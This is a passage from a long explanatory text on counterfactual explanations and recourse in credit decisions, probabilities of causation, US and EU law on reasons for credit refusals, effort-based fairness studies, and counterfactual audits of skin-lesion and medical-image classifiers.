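Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people, so they could check each recommendation against the true equations. The table shows how many recommendations worked, with the average size of the recommended changes in brackets, as a percentage of the inputs' ranges. The last row uses a linear lending model and seven variables modelled on German credit records.

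| Setting | True equations | One straight-line fit | One curved fit | Average over functions | Similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% (10.9) | 100% (11.0) | 90% (10.7) | 100% (12.2) | 89% (12.1) |
| Curved, additive noise | 100% (20.1) | 54% (20.6) | 91% (20.6) | 100% (21.9) | 98% (26.0) |
| Noise not additive | 100% (13.2) | 98% (14.0) | 70% (13.2) | 95% (13.4) | 100% (13.6) |
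| Loan approval | 100% (15.8) | 19% (15.4) | 41% (15.6) | 100% (18.0) | 94% (23.7) |

In the loan setting, advice from the single fits required changes about as small as those in the best possible advice, but it usually failed. With two other lending models, it succeeded 80 to 94 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the two newer methods because only they had a safety margin, with k set to 2 or 2.5. Advice from a single fit is calculated to land exactly on the cutoff, where a small error is enough to cause a refusal.

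In the loan setting, advice based on averaging over similar people took 50 percent more effort to follow than the best possible advice, because it has to suit a whole group. It can also fail for an unusual member of the group. In the linear setting, it succeeded only 90 percent of the time, even with the true equations. In the simulations, both methods also had the correct causal graph and there were no hidden confounders, which a real lender can't guarantee.

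### When the applicant tries again

Karimi and colleagues suggest choosing between the methods based on what the unobserved factors represent. If they are lasting facts about the person, a counterfactual is appropriate. If they may change before the next application, the average over similar people may be better. Plečko and colleagues argue that most cases lie in between, so a second application is not a strict counterfactual.

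In their example of the student who goes to office hours before retaking an exam, suppose the score is:

score = office hours (1 or 0) + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Ability, stress and sleep each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. A strict counterfactual keeps all three unobserved factors the same, so office hours would have raised the score to exactly 1, a pass. At the retake, ability is the same but stress and sleep are new. If the student attends office hours this time, the score follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 10/3, and the chance of passing is 50 percent. Without office hours, it is about 29 percent. Treating the retake as a counterfactual would hide both the risk of failing despite office hours and the chance of passing without them.

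These figures depend on a condition that Plečko and colleagues call post-recourse stability. The unobserved factors behind anything the action doesn't affect must stay as they were. For anything the action does affect, the lasting part of those factors must stay the same, and the temporary part must vary as it did before. If students were on average one unit more stressed at retakes and slept one unit worse, the condition would fail, and the chance of passing after office hours would drop to about 14 percent. The condition could also fail in a way that raises the chance of passing, if people do better on a standardised test because they have taken it before.

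If the condition holds, a lender's ordinary records show how spending varies among people with the new income, but not how one person's spending next time relates to their spending now. To model that relationship, Plečko and colleagues convert each value into a rank among people with the same values for its causes. An applicant who spends the typical amount for their income, for example, is at the 50th percentile. The model then relates the old and new ranks using Frank's copula. A copula is a function that describes how two such ranks vary together, and Frank's has a single parameter, τ (tau). People keep their rank when τ is 1, and the old rank doesn't help predict the new one when τ is 0.

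The lender can then find the applicant's current rank, draw many possible future ranks from the copula, convert each into an amount of spending at the new income, and apply its rule to each result. The share approved is the applicant's estimated chance of approval.

First applications contain no information about τ, but the lender can estimate it from records of the same people before and after they follow advice. To test whether the fitted copula is adequate, the lender simulates pairs of ranks from it and rejects it if the real pairs differ from it by more than chance would explain. A rejection could mean that the copula has the wrong shape, that the stability condition fails, or that the causal graph is wrong.

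Plečko and colleagues applied the copula to records of 10,459 people who had applied for a credit line secured on their home. They took refused applicants with many late payments and high balances, set both inputs to better values, and varied τ from 0.7 to 1. The predictions spread out as τ fell, which shows how uncertain the advice is. The data had no second applications, so they could not check whether the advice was right.

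They therefore simulated second applications based on these records. In one version, the ranks followed Frank's copula. In the other, everyone's rank rose, which breaks the stability condition. With 5,000 first applications and 500 follow-ups, the test worked as intended in the first version and usually gave strong evidence against the copula in the second.

A lender that has to reject the copula can learn directly from the pairs if it has enough of them. Plečko and colleagues prove for linear models that using a person's earlier result removes a share ρ² of the squared error that would otherwise be unavoidable, where ρ is the correlation between the person's old and new unobserved factors. If the correlation is 0.8, that share is 64 percent. In the simulation where ranks rose, learning from the pairs came closer to the truth than either the copula or a method that ignored the earlier results.

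When these methods use follow-up data, they assume that whether someone follows the advice depends only on recorded inputs. If the most determined applicants are the ones who follow it, and their determination isn't recorded, their success will make the advice look better than it would be for everyone else.

### Bounds on the probability of causation

Suppose a hospital runs a randomised trial of an AI system that recommends treatments, and 12 percent of patients die when doctors use the system, compared with 8 percent when they don't. One patient whose doctors used the system has died, and the family asks whether the system caused the death.

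The probability of necessity is the probability that the death would not have happened without the system, given that doctors used it and the patient died. Tian and Pearl showed in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how to bound it. In a trial, where there is no confounding, the bounds are:

- lower bound = (0.12 − 0.08) / 0.12 = 1/3, or 0 if the system lowers the death rate
- upper bound = the smaller of 0.12 and 0.92, divided by 0.12 = 1

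The 0.92 is the share of patients who survive without the system.

Among 100 patients treated with the system, 12 die, and about 8 would have died without it. If those 8 are all among the 12, the system caused the other 4 deaths, or one third. If the system instead saved all 8, the 12 who died were different people, and it caused every death. The trial results are consistent with either extreme and with anything in between.

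If the system never saves anyone, the 8 who would have died without it also die with it, and the probability is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. If the system saves *s* patients in every 100, it must kill 4 + *s* to produce the trial's results. The probability that it caused any given death is then (4 + *s*) / 12, which rises with the number of patients it saves.

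This matters under a "more likely than not" standard of proof, which requires a probability above one half. With these figures, the family meets the standard only if the system saves more than 2 patients in every 100. Assuming that it saves nobody would defeat the family's claim, even though the assumption may sound unfavorable to the system's maker.

Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposure at least doubles the risk. Without confounding, the lower bound equals 1 − 1 / relative risk, so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability above one half. A relative risk below 2, such as the 1.5 in this trial, doesn't show that the probability is below one half. A court that treated it as refuting causation would be assuming monotonicity, perhaps without realising it.

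Records of ordinary use can help check that assumption. If the system never saves anyone, no pattern of use can bring the death rate below the 8 percent seen without it. So if a hospital with similar patients lets doctors choose when to use the system and has a death rate of 6 percent, the system must be saving some patients.

Such records can also narrow the bounds. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug in a trial and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the trial alone gives a lower bound of only 0.125 on the probability of necessity. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The deaths among those who avoided it already make up that total, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The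 drug therefore caused both deaths among its users, and the probability of necessity is 1.

From the same figures, the risk for a surviving non-user who starts taking the drug is between 0.2 and 3.1 percent, or 0.2 percent if the drug never prevents a death. These estimates hold only if the person's susceptibility stays the same. Tian and Pearl consider this reasonable in medicine but less so in economic systems, where outside shocks keep changing people's circumstances.

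Knowing part of the causal graph can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses this partial knowledge to rule out some combinations of outcomes that the data alone would allow.

### Whether these probabilities should guide decisions

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue that doctors and patients should consider the chances that a treatment will save or kill the individual, as well as its average effect. In their example, 49 percent of men survive in a trial when they get a drug and 21 percent when they don't. The figures for women are almost identical. In a survey of ordinary use, 70 percent of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70 percent survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27 percent of those who take it survive, compared with 70 percent of those who don't.

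Mueller and Pearl calculate from these figures that the drug saves 28 percent of women and kills none, but saves 49 percent of men and kills 21 percent. They conclude that women can take it without hesitation, while men face a serious decision. They add that knowing the drug kills some men gives researchers a reason to look for a marker that identifies them.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the same data show the danger without referring to what would have happened to individuals. The men who choose to avoid the drug would all die if they took it, while 70 percent of them survive without it. Among the men who choose the drug, 70 percent survive with it and all would die without it. A doctor only needs to ask which group a man belongs to. They prove that the two approaches always detect harm in the same cases when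 researchers can properly combine trial and survey data. They also point out that the bounds shrink to a single number only under unusual conditions, such as the certain deaths in this example.

The approaches can still recommend different treatments if someone counts a death caused by treatment as worse than a death that treatment would have prevented. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, note that some researchers interpret "first, do no harm" this way, and that policies based on this interpretation will in general let more people die. *The Application Matters* (2026) uses Russian roulette as an example. A player can keep a six-chamber gun or switch to a seven-chamber gun, and each gun holds one bullet. If the two outcomes are independent, the probability that switching saves the player is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42, and the probability that it kills a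 player who would have lived is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Someone who thinks a death caused by switching is 1.5 times as bad as a death that switching would have prevented would keep the six-chamber gun, even though it is more dangerous.

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the counterfactual approach to treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud object more specifically that patients almost never learn whether treatment saved them or would have killed them, so nobody can check afterwards how well a policy based on these categories worked. When only bounds are available, the analyst must also choose a rule for deciding under uncertainty, and different rules can lead to different treatments.

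The critics have the better case on choosing treatments. A patient who wants to survive should prefer the option with the lower death rate among people like them, and Mueller and Pearl's survey data are valuable mainly because they show which people are alike. But this doesn't answer the family's question of whether the system caused a death that has already happened. A court that asks the same question is asking for a probability of necessity, even if it uses relative risk to estimate it.

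The answer's usefulness to a court depends on the law. Sarvet and Stensrud describe an interpretation of US malpractice law under which a provider is liable only if it was possible to determine, at the time of treatment, that the patient would die with the treatment and survive without it. Even a high probability of causation is not enough under this interpretation, so a trial with death rates of 12 and 8 percent could never establish liability, whatever the bounds on that probability.

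### Reporting what remains uncertain

Sensitivity analysis means repeating a calculation with different versions of an assumption that the data can't settle, to see when the conclusion changes. One example is working out that the family's case depends on whether the system saves more than 2 patients in 100. The two sides can then argue about specific evidence, such as case records in which the system caught a problem that doctors had missed.

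For the refused applicant, the uncertain quantity could be τ. Suppose each extra unit of income raises expenditure by 0.5, so the applicant, who earns 1 and spends 0.5, is at the 50th percentile for spending. The table gives the chance of approval under Frank's copula if the applicant raises their income and applies again.

| New income | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
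| 2.5 | 60% | 65% | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 78% | 97% | 100% |

An income of 2 is the strict counterfactual answer, but it brings the applicant exactly to the cutoff, so any variation in spending leaves an even chance of another refusal. An income of 3 would make approval likely for every τ in the table, but the applicant would have to triple their income.

The lender can treat the causal graph in the same way. An income of 2 reaches the cutoff under all three graphs that fit the lender's data, as long as the unobserved factors stay the same. If the lender gives advice that works under every plausible graph, it doesn't have to choose between them, but the applicant may have to do more than is necessary under the true graph.

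When a lender explains a decision, it should separate what it knows from what it assumes. It can say without qualification that it would have approved an income of 1.5 with spending of 0.5, because that follows from its own rule. It should give advice about a pay rise as a range of chances of approval, such as 69 to 97 percent for an income of 3 if τ is between 0 and 0.8. It should also say that this range depends on the assumption that the applicant's spending rises with income as other people's does. An applicant who knows that their rent is fixed could then see that the assumption doesn't fit them and that a smaller rise might be enough.

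## Accountability for credit refusals

A lender can be certain how its own rule would treat a different application, but it can only estimate how a change in the applicant's life would turn out. Which kind of information a refused applicant needs depends on whether they want to understand or challenge the decision, correct wrong data, or qualify next time.

If a clerk mistyped an applicant's income, the applicant only needs to see the recorded figure and learn that the correct one would have led to approval. Telling someone who is considering a better-paid job that a higher income would have led to approval could mislead them, because their spending may rise with their pay. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the lender would have decided differently if their recorded race or sex had been different, and usually also how the lender treats other people. Someone who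 only wants to understand the refusal may be satisfied with the two or three factors that counted most.

Lending law in the United States and Europe mainly helps people understand, correct and challenge decisions. It does much less to help them qualify next time, which is the only one of these goals that requires a causal model.

### The US duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

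The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for these rules, says in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

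Lenders often choose from a standard list of reasons, known as reason codes. The bureau describes two acceptable ways of selecting them for a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Lenders can also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

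Imagine a scorecard with three factors and a pass mark of 100:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 38 | 50 |
| Amount of debt | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| Time at address | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 101 | 110 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points on debt when compared with people who just passed, but 30 points on payment history when compared with all applicants. Two honest lenders using the same scorecard could therefore list different reasons first in their notices.

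Addressing either reason alone would not secure approval. If the applicant's debt score rose to 35, the level of people who just passed, the total would be 80. If payment history also rose to 38, the total would be 98, and the lender would still refuse because the applicant would need the 3 missing points for time at address. With these replacement values, the only irreducible set contains all three factors. A lender could reasonably leave time at address out of its principal reasons because the shortfall is small, although the applicant needs those points as much as the others.

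An applicant refused credit because of "amount of debt" wouldn't learn how much debt would be acceptable, and nobody can undo a late payment. The reasons are still true and useful. For example, someone who has never paid late would realise on reading "payment history" that the lender probably has wrong data.

The bureau's two methods suit scorecards, which award separate points for each factor. On a scorecard, a factor's shortfall is the negative of its Shapley value with independent removal. A complex model has no separate points, so the lender must first choose how to divide up the score. It is also unclear what would count as "substantially similar" for such a model. A lender that uses a single input counterfactual instead may leave out a principal reason.

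### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB tried to settle some of these questions in two circulars. In May 2022, it stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand fully. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future earnings. "Purchasing history" would probably also be too vague if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped.

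In the same circular, the bureau described the notices as a way to prevent and identify discrimination, and to help people understand decisions, correct mistakes and improve their credit. These aims cover all four uses of an explanation, but a lender can meet its duty to give notice without telling applicants how to qualify.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

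The circulars were statements of policy and created no legal duties of their own. The act, the regulation and the official comments still require lenders to give their actual reasons, with no exception for complex models. State attorneys general and other regulators can also enforce federal consumer finance law. But lenders and applicants can no longer rely on the bureau's examples of how specific a reason must be. In a dispute over a refusal based on an applicant's profession, they would have to argue from the more general wording of the regulation and comments.

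### The 2026 changes to fair lending rules

In 2026, the bureau changed other parts of Regulation B but not the duty to give reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a rule issued on April 22 removed the "effects test" from the regulation. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

Under the effects test, people could challenge a practice that was neutral on its face but disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the lender had a legitimate business justification. The bureau now holds that the act does not allow these disparate-impact claims. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the bureau had already stopped using the test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

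This makes the stated reasons less useful for challenging a refusal. Suppose a notice gives time at address as a reason, and people of one national origin tend to move more often. Before the change, an applicant could have challenged the refusal by combining that reason with statistics about who loses points for it. If the bureau is right about the act, the applicant now has to show that the lender treated people differently on purpose.

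The courts may disagree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to stop the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second lawsuit against the rule.

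Outsiders will also have less data for finding patterns that no single applicant could see, because on May 1 the bureau dropped reasons for denial from the data it requires small-business lenders to report. Other regulators remain concerned about indirect discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. It also notes that a lender must identify the company that supplied any consumer report that contributed to a refusal, so the applicant at least knows where to look for an error.

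### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The leading judgment on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

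The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a customer known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically judged her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company had already said that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it replied that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the company had met its obligation, although it had disclosed nothing further.

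CK went back to court. By then there were clear signs that the company's account was wrong. The score it had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court's expert thought CK needed to know which of her data the company had used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

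The Court of Justice required less than that, holding that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used, and having a complex system does not excuse the company from this duty. The court ruled out handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the result disclosed to CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company had to explain how it reached the actual result.

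If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The judgment therefore ruled out Austria's general rule, which denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Input counterfactuals may keep the model secret from applicants, but after this judgment lenders can't count on withholding it from a court.

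### The counterfactual in the judgment

The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find an explanation sufficient if it told CK how far "a variation in the personal data" the company used would have changed her result.

This is an input counterfactual. It describes the result the company's system would have produced if it had been given different data about CK. It doesn't cover how CK could come to have different data, or what else in her life would change with them.

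Input counterfactuals also suit the right's main purpose, which the court said is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. To do that, CK needed to know how the company had treated her data. A causal counterfactual would have required the company to make claims about her life that it could not verify from its scoring system.

The judges said only that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation in this kind of case, not that a counterfactual is always enough. A single counterfactual might also fail to show which data the company used. If the company told CK only that a different address would have changed her score, she wouldn't learn whether her age and sex had counted too. A company would probably be safer listing all the personal data it used and then describing how several changes to that data would have affected the score.

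The phrase "actually applied" also seems to count against explanations from a second model that imitates the first, as LIME's does, unless the company can show that the imitation is faithful in the case at hand. An input counterfactual is easier to check, because a court can have the company run the original system on the changed data and compare the result with what the company told the applicant.

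People who want to correct their data can rely on a separate part of the same article, which entitles them to see that data. The court distinguished this right from the right to an explanation, so CK could ask for her recorded address under the first and for an account of how it affected her score under the second.

### Newer European rights

The GDPR right may not cover a refusal in which a loan officer plays a real part, since the decision is then not solely automated. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive fills part of this gap by covering credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if they aren't solely automated. Member states must apply it through national law from November 20, 2026. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision.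 Consumers can use these rights to understand and challenge a refusal, but the lender doesn't have to work out a plan for their next application.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. People affected by such a decision can ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the act as passed in 2024, this right applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, which could affect when people can rely on Article 86. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so borrowers will often have to turn to the GDPR and the credit directive first.

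The phrase "main elements" is closer to the American "principal reasons" than to the variation described in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. A good ranking of factors could plausibly meet a lender's duty to explain the main elements, and the lender could use input counterfactuals to show how those factors affected the result.

### Colorado's right to see and correct the data

Colorado's amended AI law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, deals more directly with wrong data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose clearly when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan or new account, and give them a way to correct errors.

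Colorado's Department of Law has now adopted rules under the law. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, so companies also have to consider automated decisions about existing accounts. They also specify when a company can decline a customer's request for human review.

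Access to the full data would make a federal notice more useful. An applicant who reads "payment history" knows roughly where to look for a mistake, but not which late payment the lender recorded. With the data, they could find the wrong entry.

A model may use hundreds of inputs, and a complete list of them doesn't show which errors affected the decision. An applicant who finds three small mistakes in their record will want to know whether correcting them would change the outcome. The lender can find out by running its model on the corrected record. This is an input counterfactual that requires no search or choice of distance measure, because the new values are the true ones.

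### Measuring unequal effort

Applicants who use these individual rights would not normally learn whether women refused by a lender have to change more than refused men to get approved. Researchers have begun using counterfactuals to look for such gaps.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* examines 9,195 American mortgages from 2018. In this sample, 93.1 percent of women and 93.2 percent of men avoided serious arrears. The researchers trained a model to predict default and treated people with a high predicted risk as refused. They defined effort as the smallest weighted change in inputs such as income, debt and loan balance that would lead to approval.

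Even when the researchers trained the model to approve women and men at nearly equal rates, refused women tended to be further from approval than refused men. The researchers calculated the share of each refused group within each distance of approval. At the distance where these shares differed most, the gap averaged 12.5 percentage points over five training runs.

The size of this gap is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across the runs, and chance alone would produce some gap because the measure can't be negative. The data also contain only loans that lenders had granted, so lenders hadn't turned down any of the "refused" people. The study is better evidence that approval rates can be equal while effort is unequal than of how much more effort women need in the real mortgage market.

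Penalising unequal effort during training reduced the disparity by more than half and changed predictive performance modestly. A causal version, in which changing one input also affects others, reduced the disparity by more than 90 percent, but it harmed predictive performance more and increased expected losses. The researchers learned the causal graph for this version from the data, with some help from prior knowledge, so its results depend on causal links that may be wrong.

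Making approvals fairer can widen the gap between groups in how much refused applicants must change to be approved. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, generated 3,357 input counterfactuals using four credit datasets and one income dataset. They measured distance as the average change across all inputs, with each numerical change expressed as a fraction of the input's range. Without a fairness correction, the average extra distance for disadvantaged groups was 0.0076. Reweighting the training data to make outcomes fairer raised it to 0.0121. With 20 inputs, this is equivalent to raising the extra change from about 15 to 24 percent of one input's full range.

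The same reweighting did make approvals fairer in some cases. With one model on Taiwanese credit data, the approval rate for creditworthy women rose from 73 to 91 percent of the rate for creditworthy men. A lender that monitored only approvals would have seen this improvement and missed any increase in the effort gap.

Cavus and Yardimci had more success with a method that duplicates or discards training cases near the cutoff. It reduced the gap in the number of inputs people had to change, and they call it promising. But it could overcorrect. With one model on the income data, among people who actually had high incomes, women became 77 percent more likely than men to receive the favourable prediction.

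These results also call for some caution because Cavus and Yardimci recorded the gap as zero, rather than as a negative number, when the disadvantaged group needed less effort. Random variation could therefore only raise the average. In addition, one dataset had just 14 refused people in the disadvantaged group.

The size of the gaps also depended on the search method. Gaps were larger when the search returned the most similar real person with a favourable outcome, and close to zero when it constructed new records. An auditor could therefore find or miss a gap in the same model, depending on the method. But if the lender gives applicants the results of the first kind of search, the gap still affects them, because one group receives more demanding advice.

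Applicants who are equally far from approval can also need different amounts of effort to reach it. In the loan example, suppose two groups of refused applicants all earn 1 and spend 0.5. Each extra unit of income raises spending by 0.2 in the first group and by 0.5 in the second, perhaps because more of the second group support relatives. The input counterfactual is an income of 1.5 for everyone. But because spending rises with income, the first group needs 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 more income, while the second needs 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Cavus and Yardimci leave such causal effects to future work. Measuring them would require a causal model for each group, with the uncertainty that involves.

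*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* suggests that people could challenge unequal effort under Regulation B's effects test. The 2026 rule removed that test, so the argument now depends on the courts overturning the rule or on another law. Lenders can still measure the gap in effort and choose a model that reduces it.

Intentionally treating groups differently remains illegal, and another test is meant to detect when a model treats them differently. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) match each applicant with a member of another group who has similar finances and the same outcome in the data, then compare their feature attributions, using the same baseline for both. If each group's average were the baseline, someone earning $60,000 in a group averaging $50,000 would be $10,000 above it, while someone earning $62,000 in a group averaging $55,000 would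 be only $7,000 above it. Income would then appear to count less for the second person even if the model treated both alike.

Popoola and Sheppard report that models with fair outcomes still gave matched applicants substantially different attributions, and argue that such differences are illegal. That conclusion seems too strong. Matched applicants can differ on inputs the researchers did not match on, such as postcode, so a single rule can give them different attributions without any intent to discriminate. If a model has a field for sex, changing only that field and rerunning the model is a more direct test of whether sex affects the decision.

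## Finding why medical AI systems fail

Medical models sometimes fail because of things that an auditor can't test by changing a field, such as the lighting in a photograph, a treatment missing from the records, the outcome that the developers chose to predict, or a change of hospital. Researchers have studied a case of each. In some of these cases, even a perfectly accurate explanation of the model would not have been enough to find the fault.

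### Two versions of one skin lesion

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions that resemble it. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps for the public. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, ModelDerm is an early version of one later approved for use in Europe, and the fifth is a smaller copy of a competition winner. All five performed poorly on clinic photographs that were not in their training data and included many patients with dark skin.

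To find out what the classifiers relied on, the researchers made two altered versions of each photograph, one that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant. For this they trained a second neural network, called a generator, which takes a photograph and a target score and produces an altered photograph. Scores run from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), in ten equal bands. Training penalises the generator for missing any of three goals:

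- **Realism:** a third network, which tries to tell generated images from real ones, should fail to do so.
- **Target score:** the classifier should give the altered image a score in the chosen band.
- **Recoverability:** running the generator on the altered image, with the original score as the target, should roughly restore the original.

The penalties have weights of 1, 1 and 3. The method was introduced with a suggested weight of 100 for recoverability, which keeps the altered image very close to the original. DeGrave and colleagues lowered that weight until people could see the differences.

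They also changed the test of realism so that the third network compares each altered image with all real images. In the older method, it compares each one only with real images that have a similar score. The generator might then add hair simply because hairy skin is common among those images, even if hair doesn't affect the classifier's score. The broader comparison removes this pressure to add hair.

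The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. One collection has ordinary photographs, and the other has dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. They kept a pair only if its two images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's cutoff and showed no obvious artefacts. This left 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images, the same ones for every classifier. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw.

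### Pigment, skin texture and a pink tint

The most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. The classifiers were usually more likely to rate a darker lesion as malignant, as a dermatologist would be. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were not in its training data. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or to the number of colours in a lesion, both of which doctors use.

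Other differences were in the surrounding skin. More textured skin made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to give a benign score. Hair, brown spots and a pinker background also affected the scores, though the direction of some of these effects varied between classifiers. In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference, and it always went with a malignant score. It appeared most often for the competition classifier, whose training images showed only light skin.

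That last result could reflect skin tone, dim lighting or both, because a generator can change both at once. DeGrave and colleagues think either would be worrying. Camera makers often tune their products for light skin, so even a classifier that responds only to lighting could treat dark-skinned patients differently.

The researchers checked the effect of the pink tint without a generator by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and rerunning the classifiers. Making an image pinker lowered DeepDerm's score by as much as 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the pairs had suggested. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result for the same lesion.

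Scanoma most closely matched the dermatologists' judgments about which image in a pair looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. An explanation that matches medical opinion is therefore poor evidence that a classifier works well.

Heatmaps would probably have missed most of this, because they show only where the important information is. Pigment, colours and pigment networks all occupy the same part of the picture, and a pink tint has no specific location. This is DeGrave and colleagues' judgment, and they did not test it by having dermatologists read heatmaps, but the reasoning is convincing. Heatmaps are better at finding faults that have a definite location. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise X-rays from an emergency-room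 device, because more of the patients there had pneumonia. A heatmap can point to the device's influence if it leaves a mark in one corner, but not if it changes the contrast of the whole image.

### Whether the images show the classifier or the generator

A generated pair is the work of two networks, and the generator may be responsible for some of what the dermatologists saw. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. Their own method, from September 2026, uses only the classifier:

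1. For each reference image that the classifier calls diseased, cover different parts and rerun the classifier, to find a small set of pixels that is sufficient for that result.
2. Given an image that the classifier calls healthy, find the most similar diseased one and take the values of its sufficient pixels.
3. Choose a small rectangle in the healthy image and move its pixels step by step towards those values, rerunning the classifier each time.
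4. If the result doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

The best version of the method changed the result for 85 percent of 560 brain scans and 67 percent of 277 skin images while keeping the new image fairly similar to the original. Two generator-based methods succeeded less often within the same limits. On the skin images they succeeded more often when the researchers allowed larger changes, but some of their images showed a completely different lesion. One generator also produced images that were far more similar to one another than the originals were, which suggests that it had learned a single way to change the classifier's result. These findings support Kelly and colleagues' objection, although the experiments didn't include DeGrave's generators.

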